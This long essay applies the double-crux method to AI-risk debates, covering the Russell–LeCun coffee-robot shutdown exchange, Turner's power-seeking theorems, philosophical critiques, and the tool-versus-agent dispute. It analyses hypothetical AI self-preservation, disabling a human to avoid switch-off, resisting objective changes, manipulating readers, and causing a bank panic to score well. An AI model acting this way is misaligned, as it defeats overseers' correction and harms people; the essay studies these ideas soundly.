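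The two of them can still make progress by settling one premise, so it makes sense to start with whichever is easier to check. If the believer turns out to be wrong about it, she drops the conclusion and the argument is over. If the opponent turns out to be wrong, he now rejects only the other premise, which has become a double crux. Occasionally, both denials also rest on a single belief. A councillor might doubt that truss bridges collapse, and doubt that the planned footbridge is a truss, because the architect told him both things. "The architect knows about bridges" could then be a double crux even though neither premise is.

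This lopsidedness is common because anyone who reaches the conclusion through this argument relies on every premise, but one false premise is enough to reject the argument. Opponents can therefore have several independent reasons for rejecting it, as Ben Garfinkel did with Carlsmith's six premises.

A believer can also lack a crux. The critic of the office assistants is separately worried about stolen passwords, so she would want the company to delay the release even if she lost the argument about shutdown. Neither premise is therefore a crux for her view of the release, but both are still cruxes for the narrower claim that the assistants will resist shutdown. Two people in this situation need to say which conclusion they are discussing, or one will expect a concession that the other never offered.

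### Two questions and a test

The following procedure finds out which kind of opponent is present:

1. Ask the opponent two questions. "Suppose A did build K systems. Would you then expect failure?" "Suppose K systems do fail. Would you then worry about A?" Ask the believer the reverse: would she stop worrying if A did not build K systems, or if K systems did not fail?
2. Replace the name of K with the relevant feature, and ask again.
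3. Ask what observation would settle the premise still in dispute, and have both people say in advance what they would conclude from each possible result.

| Opponent | Expects failure if A builds K? | Worries about A if K systems fail? | Double crux, if the believer has no other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the classification | Yes | No | Classification |
| Rejects only the general claim | No | Yes | General claim |
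| Firmly rejects both | No | No | Neither premise alone |

If an opponent answers no to both questions, we should also ask whether he would change his mind if both premises were true. If he still says no, he is relying on something the argument leaves unstated, such as the hope that somebody will find a remedy in time.

Two yeses are stranger, because the opponent seems to accept both premises but reject the conclusion that follows from them. The meaning of K may have changed between the questions, which the second step should reveal. The opponent may also have moderate doubts about each premise. Suppose he gives each a 60 per cent chance of being true, independently of the other, and thinks nothing outside K fails. He then gives the conclusion a 36 per cent chance. If he became certain of either premise, that chance would rise to 60 per cent, so either one could lead him to think the conclusion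 more likely true than false.

Asking the opponent whether he accepts the general claim is not enough, because he may accept it only as long as he rejects the classification. Suppose the engineer agrees that agents resist shutdown, and has watched last year's assistants shut down thousands of times without resisting. If he learned that those assistants were agents, he might decide that agents don't resist shutdown after all. In that case the classification is not a crux for him, even though a map of the argument would show him accepting the general claim and rejecting the classification. Asking him "would you then expect failure?" reveals this, because he has to work out what else he would change his mind about.

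### An invented conversation

Ruth has argued that a company's office assistant will resist shutdown. Colin, who helped to train it, calls this science fiction.

"Suppose I could show you that your training does produce an agent," says Ruth. "Would you then expect it to resist?"

"It books people's meetings by itself," says Colin. "If that makes it an agent, it's one already, and it has never resisted anything."

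"I mean something with a fixed objective, which it goes on pursuing whatever you tell it."

"Oh. Then yes, probably. It couldn't finish the job if we'd switched it off."

"And if I proved that everything like that resists, would you worry about your assistant?"

"No, because we give it a task, and when the task ends, the goal is gone," Colin says. "If I'm right about that, will you stop asking us to delay the release?"

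Ruth admits that she won't. "I'd stop going on about shutdown. I'd still want a delay because of the passwords."

They agree to leave the passwords until after lunch. Ruth suggests that they also drop the word "agent", since she only needs to know whether the assistant keeps working towards a goal after somebody cancels the task. Colin says they could give it a long task, cancel the task halfway through, leave the assistant logged in to everything and watch what it does.

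"How often would it have to carry on before you agreed with me?" asks Ruth.

"If it did it once because of a bug, I'd fix the bug. If it carried on and hid what it was doing, even twice, I'd be on your side."

"And if it stops every time, I'd want to know whether it could tell it was being tested. If it couldn't, I'd drop the point."

Colin uses the word "agent" more broadly than Ruth, so his first answer, an example of an agent that doesn't resist, sounds like an objection to her general claim. Once she names the relevant feature, he accepts that claim and disputes the classification. They may still disagree about whether the assistant can recognise a test, but that is a much smaller question than whether AI agents are dangerous, and Colin probably knows how to investigate it.

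### Evidence that it works

Most of the evidence for double crux comes from the experience of people who teach it. Sabien concedes in the handbook chapter that the technique "has yet to receive formal study", and nobody appears to have run a controlled trial with people since.

CFAR collected questionnaires at workshops where participants paired off, found something to disagree about and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with staff on hand to help. Of 124 people who filled in the form, 49 per cent reported finding a double crux. Respondents rated the value of the conversation at 7.8 out of 10 on average. Those who found a double crux gave it 8.1 and those who didn't gave it 7.6, so most of the value, as participants saw it, did not depend on finding one.

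The 49 per cent figure is probably too high, because people who have just learned a technique from a teacher they admire may persuade themselves that some respectable reason is their crux. When a sceptic suggested this to a CFAR instructor in a later online discussion, the instructor found it plausible, though he said he had tried to allow for it in his own estimates. In his experience, a belief has one dominant crux perhaps a third of the time. He agreed that two people find a genuine double crux in about 5 per cent of cases, since both need a crux and the two have to match.

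CFAR's staff also made an informal comparison at one workshop. They taught double crux to half the participants, and discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. However, only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, and this alone might explain the result. *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* describes a larger survey from 2015, in which 135 participants answered questions about their well-being, personality, behaviour and productivity before and after attending. Many of the answers changed significantly, but this is weak evidence for double crux, which is only one of many classes at a workshop.

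*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of a similar method on AI models. Pairs of models discussed expert-level exam questions on which they had reached different answers, at least one of them correct, and a weaker model then judged. In the standard debate, each model defended its original answer to the end. In the alternative, the models looked for the crux after each exchange and could switch to the other's answer. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with the alternative and 49.2 per cent with debate. This is a large improvement, but the freedom to switch answers may have contributed more to it than the search for a crux. Exam questions also have known answers, unlike forecasts about future AI.

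Double crux also depends on people knowing what would change their minds. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested this ability in language models. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model read scouting reports on both teams and listed the questions on which it expected its forecasts to disagree. The researchers compared this list with the questions on which nine of its forecasts actually disagreed. Before the game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts disagreed about, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Overall, the two lists matched less well than if their questions had been pooled and randomly divided into two new lists.

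People may be better than these models at identifying what their own views depend on. Reber and colleagues also use "crux" more narrowly than CFAR does. They don't count an assumption shared by all nine forecasts, even if dropping it would reverse every one of them. Still, the result is a reason to take the fourth step of the technique seriously, since the first reason that comes to mind may not be the one that matters.

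### Do considered beliefs have cruxes?

In *Contra double crux* (2017), the best-known criticism of the technique, Gregory Lewis argues that double cruxes are rare because a careful person's view on most difficult subjects rests on many considerations of moderate weight. An atheist who became convinced that the existence of evil is no argument against God would probably remain an atheist for other reasons, and a believer who became convinced that it is a good argument might well keep her faith likewise. If one person's view rarely has a single crux, two people will share one much less often.

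Lewis adds that a crux for one person may not be a crux for the other. He had a bet with Carl Shulman about the quality of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. Lewis expected that losing would change his view of the institute from unfavourable to favourable, but if Shulman lost, he might reasonably keep his good opinion because of other evidence.

Lewis thinks the benefits people report from double crux come from its preconditions. Two people who are curious, humble and willing to change their minds will have a good conversation whether or not they look for a double crux. He recommends a method he has seen very good philosophers use, in which each person gives the considerations that weigh most with them and they rank these by how much each affects their confidence. They discuss the top one until it stops being productive, then move on to the next.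 Nobody has to find a consideration that is decisive, or one that matters equally to both.

CFAR's staff conceded much of this. The instructor who had worked most on the technique that year agreed that it was hard to use, that a crux on one side is often enough, and that he more often used methods that don't require a shared one. But he thought cruxes were more common than Lewis allowed, because many separate reasons can depend on one background assumption. Someone may believe that objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared because of textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in physics. Learning that they were standing on the Moon would make all of those reasons irrelevant at once. He had seen this happen in a conversation about open borders, where one person was astonished that the other expected almost no increase in immigration. They settled that question with published statistics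 and a rough estimate.

Another staff member replied that a typical belief has several cruxes. Someone who wants a higher top tax rate might change their mind if they learned that inequality is harmless, that the increase would wreck the economy, or that the government would waste the money. Lewis doubted that each of these would be decisive. He also pointed out that CFAR's staff seemed to disagree about whether a belief usually has one crux or many. People need to know this to decide whether to keep looking after they find the first one.

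Lewis proposed a way to check. If someone would certainly give up S on learning that B is false, they should be at least as confident of B as of S, because they think S can't be true without B. Lewis offered to bet, at odds of five to one in CFAR's favour, that more than a quarter of the cruxes people name would break this rule. The check is quick and works well on risk arguments. For example, a person who gives the classification a 60 per cent chance and the conclusion 70 per cent must have some reason to believe the conclusion that doesn't depend on the classification.

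But a crux that breaks the rule can still be real. Suppose this person puts failure at 90 per cent for K systems and 40 per cent for others. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If she learned that A does not build K systems, it would fall to 40 per cent. If she opposes A only when failure is more likely than not, she would then change sides, so the classification is a crux for her decision even though it fails Lewis's test.

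Lewis is probably right about broad questions such as whether advanced AI will be dangerous, where most informed people have many reasons for their view. His objection is weaker for a single two-premise argument, which needs both premises. A believer who gives up either premise has to give up the argument, though she may have other arguments for the same conclusion. An opponent is more likely to fit Lewis's description, since he may have several independent reasons for rejecting the argument.

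*Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* notes that double crux had hardly spread beyond people close to CFAR, perhaps because it is hard to learn without a teacher and plenty of examples. Dan, a CFAR staff member, expects it to be most useful when people are about to act on the answer, when each has relevant knowledge that the other can't look up, and when neither has worked out their reasoning in detail. His examples include two founders deciding whether to concentrate on improving their product, and two housemates deciding whether to have music at a dinner party.

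Published disputes about AI risk are seldom like this. The participants have usually worked out their positions over years, they have no joint decision to make, and they write partly for an audience. But a reader can still look for answers to the two conditional questions in their writing, because people arguing at length often mention what they would think if a premise they reject were true.

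## The coffee-fetching robot: Russell and LeCun, 2019

In September 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link on Facebook to "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, disagreed in the comments. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Zador and several others joined in, and a LessWrong user preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

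Russell's argument fits the two-premise form closely:

- General claim: a machine that optimises a fixed objective has reason to stop people switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off.
- Classification: the usual way of building AI produces machines that optimise a fixed objective. Russell said this covers "pretty much all present-day AI systems".
- Conclusion: if developers carry on this way, they will build machines that have reason to stop people switching them off.

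LeCun and Zador had argued against a different general claim, that machines become dangerous because intelligence brings a drive to dominate. Russell's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, so it would be unaffected even if they were entirely right about instincts.

### The toy case

Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Russell said the best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch the robot off.

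Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human will switch the robot off with probability 0.01. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button.

LeCun's main reply was that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective. If they subtract 0.05 for pressing the button, pressing it is worth 0.95 and leaving it alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the human becomes warier and the probability of a switch-off rises to 0.10, leaving the button alone is worth only 0.90, and the robot goes back to pressing it.

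In general, the robot presses when p × V > c, where p is the probability of a switch-off, V is the value of what the robot still hopes to achieve and c is the penalty. This rule supports LeCun more than the example first suggests. With one coffee at stake, any penalty above 1 stops the robot from pressing, whatever the value of p, because it never has more than 1 to lose. The rule also supports another of his replies, that the robot's interest in staying on disappears once it has delivered the coffee, since V is then zero and people can turn it off.

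Both replies depend on the job being small and the designers knowing what to penalise. If the robot expects to deliver a hundred coffees, a 0.01 chance of being switched off before the first one lowers its expected total by 1, and a penalty of 0.05 no longer deters it. A penalty on the button also doesn't stop the robot from staying on in other ways. If it can lock the kitchen door and lose only 0.002 in time, it will expect 0.998 and lock the door. Richard Mallah made this objection in the thread, arguing that there are too many caveats for designers to add each one to the objective, and that they have commercial reasons to release a machine before they have finished.

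Russell's own remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot believes that the human will reach for the switch only if something is wrong, such as a toddler on the kitchen floor, and that delivering the coffee would then be worth −1. Pressing the button is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, while leaving it alone is still worth 0.99, so the robot leaves the human in charge without any penalty. The example shows what Russell wants to change, but not whether anyone can build a capable machine that reasons this way.

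### Which premise each reply disputes

The thread contains at least eight replies to Russell, and they dispute different things.

| Reply | Made by | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The reason to stay on ends when the coffee arrives | LeCun | General claim, for limited tasks |
| Designers would include safeguard terms | LeCun | Classification or general claim, depending on K |
| Designers could add new terms later | LeCun | Classification |
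| No current system is autonomous | LeCun | Classification, for systems of 2019 |
| Instrumental goals are weak, as orangutans show | LeCun | General claim |
| Disabling people is rarely the best plan | Zador | General claim, if it is about violence |
| Even a very intelligent machine is physically vulnerable | LeCun | Unstated premise that the machine would win |
| A specialised defensive machine would beat it | LeCun, Zador | Unstated premise that the machine would win |

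Safeguard terms are hard to classify because a coffee robot with a penalty still optimises a fixed objective. If K covers every machine with a fixed objective, a robot with a large enough penalty is a counterexample to the general claim. But LeCun was talking about open-ended objectives without safeguards. If K means only those, he accepts the general claim and denies that anyone would build a K. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes kill people, which he granted, but he asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, agreed that it would be odd to leave such constraints out, but added that giving machines the right values was still a research problem.

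Zador questioned whether disabling the human is the best plan. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful risks retaliation, while an all-powerful one has endless alternatives, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He guessed that the situations in which killing everyone is optimal are close to "a set of measure 0", so a random draw would almost never produce one. Russell replied that pressing the button is optimal in the case he had defined, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

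By proposing a force field, Zador concedes that the robot would resist being switched off, so his objection applies only to the claim that it would resist by killing people. But Russell's robot had no better option than pressing the button because Russell hadn't given it one. One toy case shows that resisting shutdown can be optimal, but the general claim requires it to be optimal in a wide range of cases.

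LeCun's argument about orangutans was weaker. He said that instrumental goals must drive behaviour much less than built-in ones, or else non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. Alex Turner, who later proved theorems about power-seeking, replied that orangutans show only that some minds don't seek power. He also offered LeCun a better version, which is about the classification: if designers will be trying to build machines that don't seek power, why expect those machines to resemble humans more than orangutans?

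### What counts as optimising a fixed objective

Russell's examples of the "standard model" of AI included social media systems that maximise clicks and photo-labelling systems that minimise errors. LeCun answered that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He said that developers train a system in advance to optimise an objective, and that it then carries out its task with no regard to that objective.

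The photo labeller fits Russell's description because its training adjusted it to reduce a fixed measure of error. Once trained, though, it doesn't choose labels by working out how to keep its errors low, and it has no reason to resist being unplugged. The coffee robot does choose its actions by their expected effect on its objective. Russell's general claim is therefore about machines that pursue an objective, while some of his evidence for the classification concerns machines shaped by one. Without a further premise connecting the two, the argument equivocates.

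Russell's partial answer was that he was asking what would happen if developers kept to the same plan and made their systems better at achieving objectives. He thought people could see the problem without knowing how future systems would work. LeCun replied that nobody had a good design for a machine that invents new strategies for its objective in the real world, as opposed to games and simple simulations. Until someone did, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

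His point about autonomy is out of date. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers now build language models into agents that plan towards a goal, carry out the plan and adjust it as results come in. The premise is still missing, however, because people still dispute whether trained models pursue the reward they were trained on.

Russell and LeCun also argued about Facebook. LeCun pointed out that it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this supported his argument, because Facebook had given a hugely powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the side effects and corrected them. They agreed that Facebook's engineers had chosen a bad objective and had been able to change it, and each side's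 theory predicted this.

Russell's other example was harder for LeCun to answer. LeCun had written that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He described fossil-fuel companies as maximisers of a fixed objective, profit, and said they had foreseen the problem decades ago and defeated attempts to correct them. The example suggests that a powerful enough maximiser can obstruct correction, which the Facebook case could not show. It proves little about machines, though, because a company isn't an AI system.

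### Bengio's summary and LeCun's list

Bengio thought the crux was whether people can handle misalignment between a machine's objective and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent probability of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If he was right, the two sides might agree about AI and disagree only about how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable. Nobody followed this up. LeCun later denied that the risk was high, but neither he nor Russell gave a number, so we can't tell from the thread whether Bengio was right.

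Bengio also asked what would happen if AI systems became clever enough to foil people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun said that people could build equally powerful systems to set those objectives, rather like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator produces outputs such as images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio answered that discriminators tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one ends up producing a single kind of output. This was perhaps the most useful technical exchange in the thread, because researchers can measure how reliable a trained judge remains when another system is optimising against it.

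Near the end, LeCun listed four things on which he thought he and Russell might agree:

- Nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives.
- Objectives must therefore be open to updating.
- People must update them whenever bad effects emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through simple interaction, much as people educate children.

He then named one likely disagreement, the risk of accidentally producing systems with badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable" objectives that are powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence. Bengio replied that as agents become more powerful, they can more easily exploit a flaw in their objective and the damage grows, which leaves less time to react. In the transcript, Russell did not respond to the list.

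### A theorem about shutdown

Turner was working on a proof of instrumental convergence when the debate took place. In a review written more than a year later, he called the debate "really, really confused". He thought the participants should have been discussing how likely it was that seeking power would be optimal, or that a machine would learn to seek it, given the environment and what they believed about the machine's objective. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his December 2019 post, frames the question about shutdown in much the same way.

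*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) answers the question about optimality for Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward that depends on the state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

Their result concerns "most" reward functions in a special sense. One option tends to be optimal over another if, for any assignment of rewards to states, shuffling those rewards among the states in every possible way produces at least as many versions that favour the first option as favour the second.

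For example, suppose a robot must end up permanently in one of three states: off, in the kitchen or in the garden. Its goal is the highest average reward over unlimited time. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. "Off" gets the 3 in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. If there were a thousand possible final states besides "off", each with a different reward, switching off would be optimal in only one in 1,001 assignments.

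The theorem extends this kind of counting to environments with chance events and more complicated long-run behaviour. Roughly, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in the larger set. Designers usually represent shutdown as a single state the agent can never leave, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, the "game over" screen is one such state, and a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Avoiding immediate death therefore tends to be optimal even for reward functions unrelated to the game's normal score.

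This answers Zador better than it answers LeCun. Zador suspected that the worrying solutions were vanishingly rare, but solutions that avoid shutdown are more common than those that don't, though the same isn't true of killing people. LeCun argued that designers choose the objective, and they don't choose it by shuffling rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

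They also acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks the agent can't observe the whole state of its environment. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, but say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The result about average reward also doesn't quite cover Russell's robot, because a reward the agent gets only once doesn't change its long-run average.

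### What philosophers have done to the general claim

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. The coffee robot faces no such drawbacks until somebody adds a penalty, so the original toy case doesn't show this difference.

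Much like Svarc, Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an argument for catastrophe must show that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just some power. In the toy case, any positive p gives the robot a reason to press the button, but whether it does so depends on c, and showing that it would take over the world to protect the coffee requires much more.

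It is less clear whether survival is a convergent goal. Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, including desires about how things come about. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. This doesn't contradict Russell, whose robot cares only about coffee. In a series of choices, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, but it isn't a bias towards staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer roulette in the first round, because more possible plans begin that way.

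Tarsney gives more reason to expect an agent to choose survival. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. A dead agent can bring about only one, while a living agent can usually get the same distribution by doing nothing and has other options too. A random agent is therefore more likely to choose survival than death, and may accept some cost or risk to survive. The argument assumes that staying alive removes no options, which Gallow's roulette player cannot assume. It also doesn't show that a robot would disable the human, since that would remove the option of a future in which the human is unharmed. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

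He also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes just one outcome prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that likes just one outcome prefers the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Which option gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts its choice, therefore depends on what the agent wants.

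This matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about very powerful machines than about ones that have many rivals, as people do. The disagreement LeCun named was about very powerful machines.

Thorstad's objections to Turner's counting are more damaging, I would think, to anyone who uses the theorem as a forecast.

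He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example above, splitting "off" into ten sleeping states would make switching off optimal in ten cases out of twelve. Either designers can remove the danger this way, or a sensible agent would treat all the sleeping states alike, in which case counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

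Thorstad also doubts that shuffled rewards describe objectives a trained machine could easily have had. He gives the example that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and argues that he isn't lucky not to be a robber just because someone could swap the numbers. This is close to LeCun's view that designers choose a machine's objectives, rather than the objectives being drawn at random. Thorstad supports it by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows it can recognize the unstated limits on the request, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a machine would do with real power.

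### Where the crux lay

LeCun answered both conditional questions unprompted. He would expect trouble from a superintelligent machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards, as he would from the car without brakes. But even granting that such machines are dangerous, he wouldn't worry, because he didn't think competent people would build them. Russell wanted developers to abandon fixed objectives, not AI. He would presumably have worried much less if he had expected powerful machines to remain open to correction.

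The 2019 crux was therefore the classification. LeCun came close to identifying it when he described the disagreement as being about whether people will accidentally build very powerful machines whose objectives they cannot correct. This was a crux for whether machines would resist shutdown, but perhaps not for whether they threaten humanity's existence. On that larger question, LeCun also had his argument about defensive machines, so losing the argument about objectives might not have changed his mind.

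His word "somehow" shows what the two had left unsettled. LeCun treated the ability to change an objective as something engineers build in, and said controlling machines would be easier than controlling people because engineers can modify a machine's firmware. On Russell's argument, a capable machine has a reason to prevent that change, just as it has a reason to prevent being switched off. A robot told to "fetch coffee" will fetch less coffee if its makers change the objective to "fetch tea". LeCun accepted the general claim about shutdown, at least for badly designed machines, but did not apply it to his own remedy of changing the objective.

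Later work gives Russell some support here. Of the goals usually listed as convergent, Gallow finds keeping one's present desires the most plausible. In his simplest case, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose between two prizes, while one that changes them gets the first prize. If how much the agent likes each of the three possible results is drawn independently from the same distribution, it has a two-in-three chance of preferring to keep its desires. That is a modest bias in a simple case, and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the underlying principle, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

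Much of the thread did not address this question. The argument over whether machines need instincts was about a claim Russell hadn't made. Russell and Zador also debated whether pressing the button was optimal in a toy case that LeCun didn't need to dispute. LeCun spent part of one reply on a *Vanity Fair* article in which, he said, Russell had called him stupid. Turner's complaint that nobody had defined the probability of power-seeking was fair, but a perfect definition would have helped more in Russell's dispute with Zador than in his dispute with LeCun.

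In 2019, nobody asked LeCun what he would expect a machine to do if it could tell that an update to its objective was coming. Bengio came closest when he asked about machines that foil attempts to set their objectives and about how little time people might have to react. Bengio and LeCun were still arguing about related questions in 2026, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has criticised the design for autonomous machines that LeCun later proposed.

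## Tools, agents and predictors without goals

Russell and LeCun had fairly similar ideas of what a dangerous machine would look like, and argued about whether competent people would build one. An older dispute is about which machines belong in the dangerous class. Both sides of that dispute think very capable agents could be a threat, but they disagree about whether a machine that only answers questions belongs in the same class, and whether people would keep it limited to answering questions.

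### Karnofsky's tool

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend the institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he summarised the institute's argument, a machine vastly more intelligent than people would try to maximise a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and would reshape the world to do so. The result would be disastrous unless somebody had chosen the function with great care. Here K is the class of very powerful utility maximisers, and the classification is the claim that AGI will be one.

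Karnofsky accepted the general claim, and in one respect went further than the institute. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the utility function. But he rejected the classification. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could, but only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

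Karnofsky thought a tool and an agent differ in one step of a program. Both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, so he thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work".

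Karnofsky had already heard three objections. The first was that AGI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably turn into an agent. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. The second was that a tool would need to act in order to gather data. He answered that it could recommend gathering more and wait for approval. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He didn't really deny this, but said that anyone so reckless would ignore the institute's safety theory as well, so the remedy was to stop them from launching the agent.

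### Two replies that dispute different things

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied later that year. His main argument was that displaying a plan is closer to acting than it sounds. A map program can draw a line on a screen, but a program with a plan for curing a disease has to choose among a huge number of possible explanations. An obvious way to choose is to model the reader and pick the explanation with the best effect on the reader's beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease and the program reports that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and kills himself, so the report turns out to be true and the disease is gone at no cost.

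This attacks Karnofsky's classification by suggesting that a question-answering machine may share whatever makes agents dangerous. Yudkowsky also argues that people would have to take many of the tool's answers on trust. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions, and nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence whether it will make a protein that cures cancer. Systems outside K could fail in this way even if tools and agents were as different as Karnofsky thought.

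Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally waits for human approval. A car's stability control acts without first showing the driver a suggestion, and a high-frequency trading program places its own orders. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops this observation into a full argument.

Part of the argument is economic. Suppose a trading program needs one second to choose a trade and its supervisor needs one second to approve it. Removing the supervisor would double the speed. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, each trade takes 1.01 seconds, nearly all of it spent on approval, and removing the supervisor would make trading 101 times faster. The incentive to remove the supervisor therefore grows as the program improves. Gwern adds that the human may eventually contribute nothing. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters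 at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The other part is that an agent with enough experience should be at least as intelligent as a tool, because it can always decline to act and just answer the question. It should often do better, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to think. For example, a medical trial that adapts to its early results can often stop after a fraction of the usual number of patients.

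Gwern mentions some dangers of tools, but his main argument would work even if tools were perfectly safe and possible to build. It supports the classification by adding a premise about incentives that the original argument left unstated, namely that developers will choose whichever system performs better and nobody will stop them. This premise needs its own box on an argument map, because a person can accept that agents outperform tools and still expect governments to restrict agents. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop" the change, though he thinks the pressure for it will always be there.

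### Banning the word

Before deciding who is right about tools, it would help to know how much of the dispute is verbal. David Chalmers gives a test for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). His opening example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the far side. Onlookers agree about how both moved but argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

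For Chalmers, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what some word means. The test has three steps:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it about which the two sides still disagree, and which is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the two sides can argue about the sentence instead. If there is none, it probably was.

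People arguing about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his ex-wife, but people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have no disagreement left once they stop using "planet". This test can mislead when the language has no other words for the subject, as might happen in a moral argument without the word "good", but Chalmers thinks such cases are rare.

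As a rough guide, he counts a sentence as part of the dispute if agreeing that the sentence is true would lead both sides to accept the original claim, and agreeing that it is false would lead both to reject the claim. The same two conditionals define a double crux, so someone who bans a word and finds such a sentence has usually found a double crux as well.

In the discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, a commenter asked what the difference between a tool and an agent is "if we taboo the words". ("Taboo" is LessWrong's term for banning a word.) The commenter first suggested that an agent pursues its own goals and a tool pursues somebody else's, but this fails for machines, because programmers set the goals of both. Another person suggested that an agent carries out its plan and a tool reports it, in which case anyone can turn one into the other by changing a single instruction. The first commenter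 then objected that reporting is also an act, and that a clever enough program could take the effects of its reports into account.

Suppose a system does nothing but display the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it displays 2 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 2 per cent. If it displays 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the expected squared error is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the first and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for the second. A system rewarded for low squared error would therefore do better by causing the panic.

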